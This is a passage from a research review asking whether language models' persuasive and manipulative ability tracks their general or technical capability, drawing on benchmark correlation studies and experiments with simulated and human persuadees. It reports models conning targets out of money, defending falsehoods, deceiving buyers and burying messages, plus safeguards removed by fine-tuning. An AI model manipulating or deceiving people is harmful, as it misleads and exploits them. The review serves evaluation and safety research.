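Safety tests were less consistent. Benchmarks meant to measure bias, refusal or the ability to recognise unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with others of the same kind. Because a concept such as bias may cover several unrelated things, Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made. Tests of ethics correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other.

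Rankings leave out detail, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether a model would get a question right, first assuming one underlying trait for both benchmarks and then a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using two traits improved the predictions by only 0.012 for pairs of capability tests, and by the same amount when one test was about ethics. The improvement was 0.062 when one test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

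A model may be able to persuade people but refuse to do so. If a persuasion test counts refusals as failures, its scores could correlate weakly with technical scores even when persuasive and technical ability are closely related.

The way a benchmark is graded can have a similar effect. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge free-form answers, while others compare answers with a key. Desai and colleagues analyzed reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and found that sharing a model judge predicted agreement between benchmarks much better than sharing a purpose did. Once they accounted for shared judges, a shared purpose no longer predicted greater agreement. Hacking tests usually have a definite right answer, while persuasion tests judged by a model do not, so a low correlation between them could partly reflect the grading.

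Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before making these comparisons, and they suggest doing so in future work. Until someone does, it is hard to tell how much the ethics tests share with particular capability tests beyond general ability.

### Social tasks in the existing tests

None of these studies was designed to show where social skill fits, and most of their tests have little to do with people. The four kinds of ability in Ilić and Gignac's study were reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. Of the ten benchmarks in the 156-model study, τ²-Bench was the closest to a social task. The model acts as a customer-service agent and talks to a simulated customer. The benchmark's loading was 0.82, so the general factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation in its scores. That is a strong link, but the agent succeeds by solving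 the customer's problem, which also involves using software and following company rules. The single score doesn't separate these skills from the conversation.

HELM includes tests that require judgements about people. One of them, BBQ, describes ambiguous situations and checks whether models fall back on stereotypes. For example, a model told that two people often go to the gym and asked which of them is strong should answer that it can't tell. BBQ was designed to measure bias, but it loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor in the study by Burnell and colleagues. Using different models, Desai and colleagues similarly found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A HELM task that asks models to recognise toxic comments also loaded mainly on reasoning. Both tasks involve social content, but a careful reader could do well on them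 without good social skills.

BIG-Bench Hard comes a little closer to testing everyday social understanding. Its tasks include spotting sarcasm, choosing the funniest small change to the name of a film or band, and predicting how a typical person would judge the cause of an event in a story. Kearns hid each task in turn and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those capabilities related to the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table compares his errors with those from predictions based on model size alone. Lower numbers are better.

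| Hidden task | Error using size alone | Error using capabilities from the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 3.26 | 0.53 |
| Humorous names | 1.82 | 0.35 |
| Judgements about causes | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 3.56 | 1.16 |

Scores on the other tasks reduced the error in predicting sarcasm scores by 84%, compared with 68% for the average task. Most of the other tasks were puzzles about logic, objects or dates, so this is decent evidence that recognising sarcasm is not a separate ability in language models. It isn't conclusive, because the tasks about humour and causes were among the 18 that Kearns used to predict sarcasm, and they may have contributed much of the improvement.

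Hugging Face's second leaderboard also included something like a test of theory of mind. One of its six benchmarks, MuSR, consists of puzzles set in stories, and some ask where a character would look for an object that someone else may have moved. To answer, the model has to track what that character saw. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* found that every benchmark on the leaderboard loaded significantly on the general factor. But MuSR also includes murder mysteries and team-assignment problems, so its overall score doesn't measure theory of mind alone.

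*Benchmark^2* reports agreement between a test of emotional understanding and a test of following instructions, which fits the same pattern. Together, these results make it likely that models with high general ability are also better at answering questions about people. They don't give a reliable figure for the loading, because most of these tests have little social content or mix it with other demands.

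A test that seems to demand intelligence can also fall outside the general pattern. In a separate experiment in the 156-model paper, ten models attempted visual pattern puzzles similar to those in human intelligence tests. Their puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could easily be moderate, but the result is a reason not to assume that every untested ability would fit the general pattern closely.

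### The comparison with people

Ilić and Gignac note that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that a general intelligence factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. People with higher general intelligence also tend to do better on tests of emotional intelligence whose problems have better and worse answers. But the two abilities are not identical, so someone can be excellent at mathematics and bad at noticing that a friend is upset.

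The same may be true of language models, perhaps with a stronger link because their general factor is larger, but that depends on what causes the factor. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical pattern, from a general ability that produces the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson long ago proposed another explanation, that tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. If one general ability drives performance on all the tests, persuasion will probably depend on it too. On Thomson's account, persuasion will correlate with hacking only to the extent that both use the same small abilities.

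Models can also be good at many things at once for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text from the internet and try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. People learn about emotions largely by living among other people, whereas a model learns about both grief and computer programming from text. More text and computing power could therefore improve both skills even if they had little else in common. The skills could be more closely linked in models than in people, but the link might also break more easily when a developer trains a model for one purpose.

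### From understanding people to influencing them

A test question about someone's feelings has an answer that a grader can check. To persuade that person, a model has to decide what to say, respond to objections and keep the conversation going, and the outcome depends partly on the person. A model might correctly identify that someone is angry and then say something that makes them angrier. It might also persuade someone without understanding them well, by giving a clear argument that works on most people.

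Even the broadest benchmark study provides little evidence about this second skill, because Desai and colleagues left out tests that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation. That excludes experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues.

A developer might try to bridge the gap in two steps. Technical skill correlates with understanding people, and understanding people presumably correlates with persuading them, so technical skill should correlate with persuasion. But correlations don't carry over so neatly. If technical skill correlates with social understanding at *a*, and social understanding correlates with persuasion at *b*, the correlation between technical skill and persuasion can lie anywhere between

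> *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, both strong correlations in most fields, the correlation between technical skill and persuasion could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. Technical skill could therefore predict persuasion almost perfectly or not at all. If *a* and *b* were both 0.9, the range would narrow to between 0.62 and 1, and the two-step argument would be somewhat convincing. Existing evidence on social tests roughly supports a high *a* but doesn't establish *b*. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by measuring persuasion and technical skill in the same models.

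## Whether persuasion scores follow general capability

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* comes close to making that comparison. It takes nine automated persuasion tests from earlier studies and runs them all on the same fifteen models. It then checks whether the tests rank the models alike and whether the rankings follow general capability.

The models range from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that answered 29% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which both answered 92% correctly. The researchers ran ten of the models on local hardware and used online services for the other five, which they treat as the frontier models. Each model's capability score is the average of its standardised results on MMLU-Pro and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The models rank in much the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

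GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in all seven of the nine tests that needed one. In three of the original studies, each model had tried to persuade a copy of itself, so a model that gave in easily could have looked like a good persuader. GPT-4o graded the tests that needed a judge. A simulated persuadee may not react as a person would, but which model plays the persuadee doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers repeated two of the tests with a Claude model as the persuadee, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83.

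A model that refused to take part scored zero for that attempt, the same as if it had tried and persuaded nobody. That is a fair way to describe a model as released, but it greatly affects what the scores mean, because a low score can reflect refusals rather than a weak ability to persuade.

### Four of the tests

In Subjective Opinion, each model argues for 100 debatable claims about social or political issues. For each claim, it exchanges seven messages with the persuadee, which rates its own support on a five-point scale before and after. The score is the change in support as a share of the largest change possible, so moving the persuadee from 3 to 4 counts as half.

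In False Claim, the model receives a factual question and a wrong answer, and has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. It does this for 120 questions, using eleven techniques for each, such as appealing to authority or popular belief. The persuadee reads the paragraph and answers the question. The score is the share of replies that contain the false answer.

OpenAI has tested its own models with two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist and has up to ten turns to talk a target with $100 into donating some of it. The score is the average donation over 250 conversations. In MakeMeSay, the model has a secret codeword and must get the persuadee to say it first. For example, if the codeword were "umbrella", the model might bring up rainy weather. After 15 rounds, the persuadee tries to guess the codeword. The model wins only if the persuadee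 has said the word and fails to identify it.

Four other tests involve mostly honest persuasion: talking someone into eating less meat, justifying a choice between two arguments, rewriting a text to make it more persuasive, and getting a reluctant person to agree to a harmless request. The ninth test is a debate in which the model defends a wrong answer. Its results were unstable, so the researchers left it out of most of their analysis.

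### Little agreement on the best persuader

Seven different models ranked first on at least one of the nine tests. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and no pair correlated above 0.73. Correcting for noise in the scores raised the average only to 0.29, so the tests seem to measure different things. The average correlation is also uncertain because it depends on which models were tested, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.50.

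Most of the agreement came from weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten local models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests, which gives some support to the argument that a very weak model is also a comparatively weak persuader, but the ranking of the other models depends on the test.

The zero correlation for the frontier models may exaggerate the disagreement. The five models cover only a narrow range of capability, which by itself lowers correlations. Any strong persuader may also be able to sway GPT-4.1-mini, which would hide differences between the best ones. Five models is also a very small sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* when they compared two safety tests for AI agents. With seven models the tests correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off,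 but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. In a quarter of the random groups of seven they drew from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

### The correlation with capability

To compare persuasion with capability, the researchers adapted a method from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who wanted to know whether progress on safety tests was really just progress in general capability. Ren and colleagues started with a table *B* of models' standardised scores on twelve capability benchmarks. They found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models vary most, and gave each model the score

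> capability = *B* · *PC*₁,

where *PC*₁ is the list of weights. They then calculated the rank correlation between these capability scores and the scores on each safety test. With only two benchmarks, the weights are equal whenever the benchmarks correlate positively, so averaging MMLU-Pro and IFEval ranks the models exactly as the full method would.

The persuasion tests gave very different results.

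| Test | What the model has to do | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a debatable claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk someone into eating less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick someone into saying a codeword | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win agreement to a harmless request | 0.50 |
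| MakeMePay | Con someone out of money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Make someone believe a falsehood | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, 95% of random rankings would have a correlation with capability between −0.52 and 0.52, so the correlation for Benign Request could just about be chance. Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, and they count anything below 0.40 as low. Subjective Opinion is more closely correlated with capability than most capability benchmarks are with each other, and Rationale and Reduce Meat are close to the average.

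This is good evidence that persuasion and general capability are not fully independent. All five tests of rational persuasion correlated with capability at 0.50 or higher. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, a model one standard deviation below average in capability would have about a 20% chance of being above average on Rationale, and about a 2% chance on Subjective Opinion. Capability also explains much of the correlation between these tests. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlated at 0.56, but the correlation fell to −0.01 once the researchers removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted.

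However, the models date from 2023 to 2026, so part of the correlation may reflect only their age. Fifteen models are also too few to estimate the correlation within a single generation.

### Capable models that decline to manipulate

The low and negative correlations all come from tests of manipulation. A model's score on these tests depends on its willingness to attempt the task as well as on its ability when it tries, so general capability could still help a model manipulate people despite these correlations.

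In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to defend. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs that declined the task, either openly or by correcting the claim, ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. More capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (a correlation of −0.81).

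In the paragraphs where GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it succeeded 91% of the time. The median model succeeded 63% of the time. If we assume that a paragraph which declines the task never plants the false answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall success rate would be about

> 0.36 × 0.91 = 33%.

A model with only median skill that declined as rarely as EXAONE would reach

> 0.88 × 0.63 = 55%.

The better liar would finish well behind.

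When the researchers scored every model only on the paragraphs that argued as instructed, the ranking followed capability, and the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the ability to manipulate also grows with general capability, though the comparison isn't quite fair. A model that declines most of the time may comply mainly in the easier cases, such as those where the false answer is more believable, which would inflate its success rate.

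MakeMeSay scores also correlated with capability, at 0.58, even though the game tests manipulation, since the model can win only by hiding what it is doing. That figure includes Claude Fable 5.1, which had the third-highest capability score but scored zero because it refused all 50 games. A rough calculation from the rankings suggests that the correlation would be about 0.8 without it.

General capability gave no indication of how a model would score on MakeMePay, which resembles ordinary fraud more than the other seven tests do. This result is harder to explain. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every conversation, but the correlation would probably still be weak without them. Other models may have declined indirectly by playing the con artist half-heartedly, which the researchers measured only for False Claim. Extra capability also may not help much with getting money out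 of a wary target.

Outright refusals affected the overall results less than these examples might suggest. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. The five rational persuasion tests correlated with one another at 0.56, compared with 0.03 among the three manipulation tests and 0.06 between the two groups. But the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and after they corrected for that, this split was no longer statistically significant.

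Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. Its manipulation scores alone might suggest that it was one of the least persuasive models tested. A developer therefore can't use such scores to argue that a model lacks the ability without first getting it to try. OpenAI runs MakeMePay and MakeMeSay on versions of its models from before and after safety training, but outside researchers usually can't test the earlier versions.

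### Testing willingness on its own

In their experiments with people, Akbulut and colleagues separate willingness from ability by also counting the manipulative cues in what the model writes. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measure willingness alone. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*, records whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. They argue that an attempt that fails on one person may still work on another. Testing attempts also avoids persuading real people of dangerous things.

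The test covers 600 topics, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and serious crimes. The model is instructed to persuade a simulated user who starts out disagreeing, with a belief of at most 20 out of 100. A separate model then classifies whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and another checks for refusals. The classifier agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a deliberately difficult sample. But the classifier was no better than chance at rating the strength of persuasion on a 100-point scale, so the test can't be used to measure persuasive ability.

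All the models tried to persuade on harmless topics. On the most harmful topics, how often they tried varied widely and did not follow capability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and OpenAI's much stronger o3 both nearly always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on roughly 30% of these topics.

Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but refused every time they asked it for direct help with the same acts. A model's refusal to help with a crime is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to talk someone into committing it. A developer who sees a model refuse to help with an attack in a technical test can't assume that it will also refuse requests to manipulate.

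Willingness can also change quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates across five kinds of serious crime fell from between 9% and 39% to between 0% and 2%. Developers can also make models less willing. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported that by August 2025 Google had made a version of Gemini 2.5 that was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than the versions tested first. But in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that the newer Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, while recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost none on extreme topics.

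These are all strong models from leading companies, so the differences probably come from post-training and company policy. A technical score would be little help in predicting those differences.

### How often models manipulate in different settings

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for a stable tendency to manipulate and didn't find one. They tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, varying the instructions, the rewards and how useful manipulation would be. In one setting, a model sells a product with known defects to a buyer who asks five factual questions. In another, it sits on a hiring committee while secretly favouring one candidate. The others are a negotiation, a debate, a village whose members share a fund, and an email inbox that the model sorts for its user.

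The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation between pairs of settings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs were negatively correlated. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld 99.7% of its tokens from the common fund in the village, but gave misleading or false answers to only 19% of the buyer's questions. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales task.

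With six models, the standard error of a single rank correlation is about 0.45 when the true value is zero, so even the correlation of −0.60 between the debate and the village could easily be due to chance. The average over ten pairs is more informative, but it still depends on the same six models.

The settings also differ in what they measure. The debate score records whether simulated jurors changed their minds, which depends on skill. The sales score counts untrue answers, which a model can give without being convincing, and a villager can keep its tokens without persuading anyone. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from treating quite different behaviour as manipulation. The result supports Zaman and colleagues' advice to test several settings, but it provides little evidence on whether models that manipulate well in one setting also do so in another. Zaman and colleagues also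 didn't compare their rankings with capability.

A less capable model may be worse at manipulating people and still do it more often when it shouldn't. In the researchers' inbox task, the company wants the model to bury messages about a sensitive topic, such as complaints about billing. Even when explicitly told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message, Llama 3.3 70B mishandled sensitive messages about 20 percentage points more often than other messages. The gap was below 6 points for each of the other five models. Llama was the oldest of the six and the only one not trained to reason before answering, and the researchers suggest that it follows prohibitions less reliably.

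### From general capability to hacking and biology

None of these studies compared persuasion scores with scores for hacking or weapons biology. MMLU-Pro and IFEval measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and a model can do well on both without being able to break into a network. To use these studies to infer persuasive power from a technical test, a developer has to assume that scores on that test also follow general capability. The bounds in the previous section show how much uncertainty this assumption adds.

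If a hacking test correlated with the capability score at 0.9, its correlation with Rationale could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.92. A model that failed the hacking test badly would probably be somewhat worse than average at this kind of honest argument, but the failure could be either strong or weak evidence of that. The test's correlation with MakeMePay could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.40, so the developer couldn't tell whether a model with a bad hacking score was more or less likely to be good at the con.

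## How model size and training change persuasive effect

Simulated persuadees may not react as people do, so several teams have tested models on people. In a typical experiment, a model argues for one side of a political issue. The researchers then measure its persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points (pp), between the people it tried to persuade and a control group. Most of these teams compare models by size or by the computing power used in training, which usually correlate with technical ability but don't measure it.

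### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short arguments about ten American policy issues. They then asked 25,982 US adults for their opinions. Some first read one of these arguments, some read one by a human writer, and the control group read nothing. The open models that the researchers fine-tuned all received the same instruction training, so that differences in post-training wouldn't obscure the effect of size.

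A message from a model of average size in the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 pp. The effect grew with the logarithm of size:

> difference in persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size).

A model ten times larger is 2.9 percentage points more persuasive, whatever the size of the smaller model. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues call this sharply diminishing returns.

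Returns may diminish even faster among the largest models. Developers hadn't published the sizes of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the two strongest models in the experiment, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. At that size, the formula predicts they would be 4.7 percentage points more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model, but in a direct comparison neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. This is only weak evidence that much of the slope comes from the smallest models, because estimates for single models are noisy and a test for extra curvature found none.

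To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored each message out of 3 for task completion, based on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, but the effect rose steeply between averages of 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasion.

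Size may still matter after this adjustment, because larger models complete the task more reliably and this may help them persuade. But the adjustment suggests that extra size stops helping much once a model can write a coherent argument for its assigned side. The strongest models already had perfect scores for task completion. The analysis was exploratory, though, and 24 models are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from size beyond basic competence.

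Hacking tests require much more than this basic competence, so a model can fail them and still write a persuasive message.

### Size in conversation

A model can answer objections in a conversation but not in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking with the model was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

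The researchers measured scale by training compute, the number of calculations used in a model's initial training on a large body of text. Across all 17 models in this analysis, tenfold more compute went with a persuasive effect 1.59 pp larger (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The researchers also held post-training constant for the open models by training each on the same 100,000 example conversations. Among these models, which differed in little besides size, the same increase in compute went with an effect 1.83 pp larger (1.42 to 2.25).

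Among models that their developers had post-trained, the gain was only 0.32 percentage points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the gain found in the open models, so on its own it can't show that size had stopped mattering. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute behind closed models, and errors in those estimates would tend to make the trend look flatter than it is.

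Post-training may also affect how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5, which had more than five times the estimated compute, and 9.1 pp for Grok 3, which had about twelve times as much. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of only 8.6 pp, although the researchers believe the two versions differed only in post-training. In a head-to-head comparison, the newer version was 3.5 pp more persuasive. Based on the trend across all models, getting the same gain from size would take about 160 times as much compute.

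The gap in persuasion between the two versions shows that size is a poor guide to persuasion among leading models. But we can't tell from this comparison whether OpenAI's changes improved persuasion alone or many skills at once. Post-training can also make a model better at coding, science and following instructions, so two versions of the same size may still differ in technical ability.

### Training for persuasion

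Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a second model, called a reward model, on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote several possible replies, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In the second method, they fine-tuned the persuading model to imitate successful conversations.

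Choosing replies with the reward model made two open Llama models 2.3 pp more persuasive on average. Imitation added 0.26 pp, which could easily be chance. For the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the reward model raised the persuasive effect from about 6 pp to about 9 pp. That made the 8B model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train.

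On the trend across all models, a 50-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of about 2.7 pp in persuasive effect, so better selection of replies made up for roughly the whole gap in size. Even without this selection, the small Llama model had around two thirds of GPT-4o's effect. A model of its size would normally do much worse than GPT-4o on technical tests, and choosing among its replies would not improve its score on a hacking task. Its parameters stayed the same throughout, so the gain from selection, unlike the difference between versions of GPT-4o, can't come from a general improvement in the model that wrote the replies.

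The reward model that chose the small model's replies, however, was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg describes the result as showing that very small models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning the persuading models had little effect, and the gain came from selecting among their replies. The experiment doesn't establish that an 8-billion-parameter model could do as well without a stronger model choosing its replies.

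That help may not matter much for a safety case, because a developer who releases a small open model can't control what others connect it to, and a technical test of the small model alone won't show how persuasive the combined system is. Someone with access to GPT-4o might simply use GPT-4o, so the small model would mainly appeal to people who want to avoid a company's monitoring of conversations or need a model that won't refuse.

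The same selection method helped much less with models that companies had already post-trained, adding 0.63 pp on average. This is perhaps because those models tend to produce similar replies each time, leaving little difference to select on. Because the method helps weak models more than strong ones, it narrows the differences in persuasiveness that a technical score might otherwise predict.

A smaller experiment did find a benefit from fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or arguments from one of four models on ten political issues. Three of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first was trained on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. The second was then trained on a collection of persuasive arguments, and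 it moved attitudes 0.30 standard deviations further than the first. The third was further trained to prefer more persuasive arguments over less persuasive ones, but it did no better than the second.

The fourth model, GPT-4, had no more effect than the neutral texts. The persuasion-trained Llama therefore beat a much larger model by about half a standard deviation. Taken at face value, this is even stronger evidence that training matters than the reward-model result, because no stronger model was used to select the small model's words.

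There are good reasons for caution, though. GPT-4 Turbo was among the more persuasive models in the 2024 single-message experiment, so GPT-4's complete failure here is surprising and may reflect this experiment's set-up. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister their experiment. They also didn't test Llama before it was trained to imitate conspiracy websites, so its gain from the next round of training is measured against the model that came out of that training, and some of the gain may be recovery from it.

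Other researchers train models to persuade simulated people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model considerably more persuasive to another language model. The improvement carried over to two persuadee models not used in training, but the small model was still less persuasive than frontier models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training signal based on the simulated persuadee's beliefs after every turn, rather than only at the end of the conversation. These methods make training cheaper because they don't require thousands of human participants, but what a model learns from persuading other models may not carry over to persuading people.

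### Leading models compared

By late 2025, companies had released models that were much stronger at mathematics and coding than those in the earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people in two experiments, which covered a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Their main measure was the share of people who supported the model's side afterwards, compared with a control group. The results aren't comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured average movement on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from just below the middle of a scale to just above it counts as a new supporter but barely changes the average.

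In the first experiment, run in August 2025, models argued for the lower fees and against the higher minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive on both topics. Grok 4 was last on immigration and third on the minimum wage, just ahead of GPT-4.1.

For the second experiment, that November, the researchers replaced every model except Grok 4 with a newer one from the same company. This time the models always argued against the person's existing view. Half the people talked with a model told simply to persuade them, and half with one told to rely on facts and evidence. The table gives the effects across both topics.

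| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The standard errors are large, about 2 to 5 pp, partly because persuasion worked much better on some topics and sides than on others. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise, and on that topic Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 6.0 pp, about three standard errors. The models almost never declined to argue, so refusals can't explain the ranking, whereas they could in tests of manipulation.

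Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more politically persuasive, based partly on a comparison with campaign advertising. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human-made advertisements. In the August experiment, the four newer models moved support on immigration by an average of 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for a campaign-style video. These results fit the conclusion, but they come from different models in different experiments, and general ability isn't the only thing that changed between the two experiments.

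Their own data allow a somewhat better test. Both experiments included Grok 4, so older and newer models can each be compared with it. The next table shows how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4.

| Company | Topic | Older model's lead | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Immigration | 3.6 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Anthropic | Minimum wage | 3.2 pp | 6.0 pp |
| Google | Immigration | 2.1 pp | 3.2 pp |
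| Google | Minimum wage | 1.4 pp | 2.9 pp |
| OpenAI | Immigration | 0.2 pp | 3.8 pp |
| OpenAI | Minimum wage | −1.0 pp | 3.8 pp |

All six leads over Grok 4 grew, which is consistent with newer models persuading better. But the six increases aren't independent evidence, since an unusually low result for Grok 4 in November would have increased every lead. The leads may also have changed because the second experiment used different people and both sides of each topic. Even the largest increase, for OpenAI on the minimum wage, is only about two standard errors. The newer models also had both new post-training and greater ability, so even a real improvement wouldn't show which was responsible.

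Comparing models within each experiment gives the conclusion less support. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning, roughly double the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier. In August, Grok 4 was probably the strongest of the four models on such exams, yet it was no more persuasive than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The November result is a weaker counterexample, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were newer than Grok 4 and may have been stronger overall.

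The choice of technical test matters too. Chen and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reputation as the best model for coding and computer use. Ranking the four November models by coding would have put the most persuasive one first. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement between coding and persuasion would be weak evidence of a link.

The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. GPT-5 was 9.4 pp less persuasive when told to rely on information, more than the 6.9 pp gap between the best and worst models overall. It had the largest effect of the four models with the plain prompt and the smallest, behind Grok 4, with the information prompt. The standard errors leave the exact order under each prompt uncertain. But a prompt doesn't change a model's general ability, so at least some of the difference in persuasiveness between these models must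 come from how they try to persuade.

The experiments with 707 issues had produced the opposite result, with the information prompt 27% more persuasive than a basic one. A developer who tests persuasion with only one prompt could therefore badly underestimate a model, and the most persuasive prompt may differ between models.

### Capability or post-training

Models tested in late 2025 were more persuasive than those of early 2025, but apparently not by much. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, on British political issues. They measured opinion on the same kind of 100-point scale as the experiments with 707 issues. The average effect in their first two experiments, mostly in late 2025, was 13.9 pp, compared with 11.8 pp for the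 best version of GPT-4o in spring 2025.

Even this difference of about 2 pp may overstate the newer models' advantage. All of them used an information prompt, while the figure for GPT-4o is an average over eight prompts, some of which worked poorly. The newer conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes, and elite debaters had picked the ten issues because they were easy to argue. But 13.9 pp is an average over several models, and the strongest presumably did better. Most of the data behind that average also predates the newest of the six models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which may have done better still.

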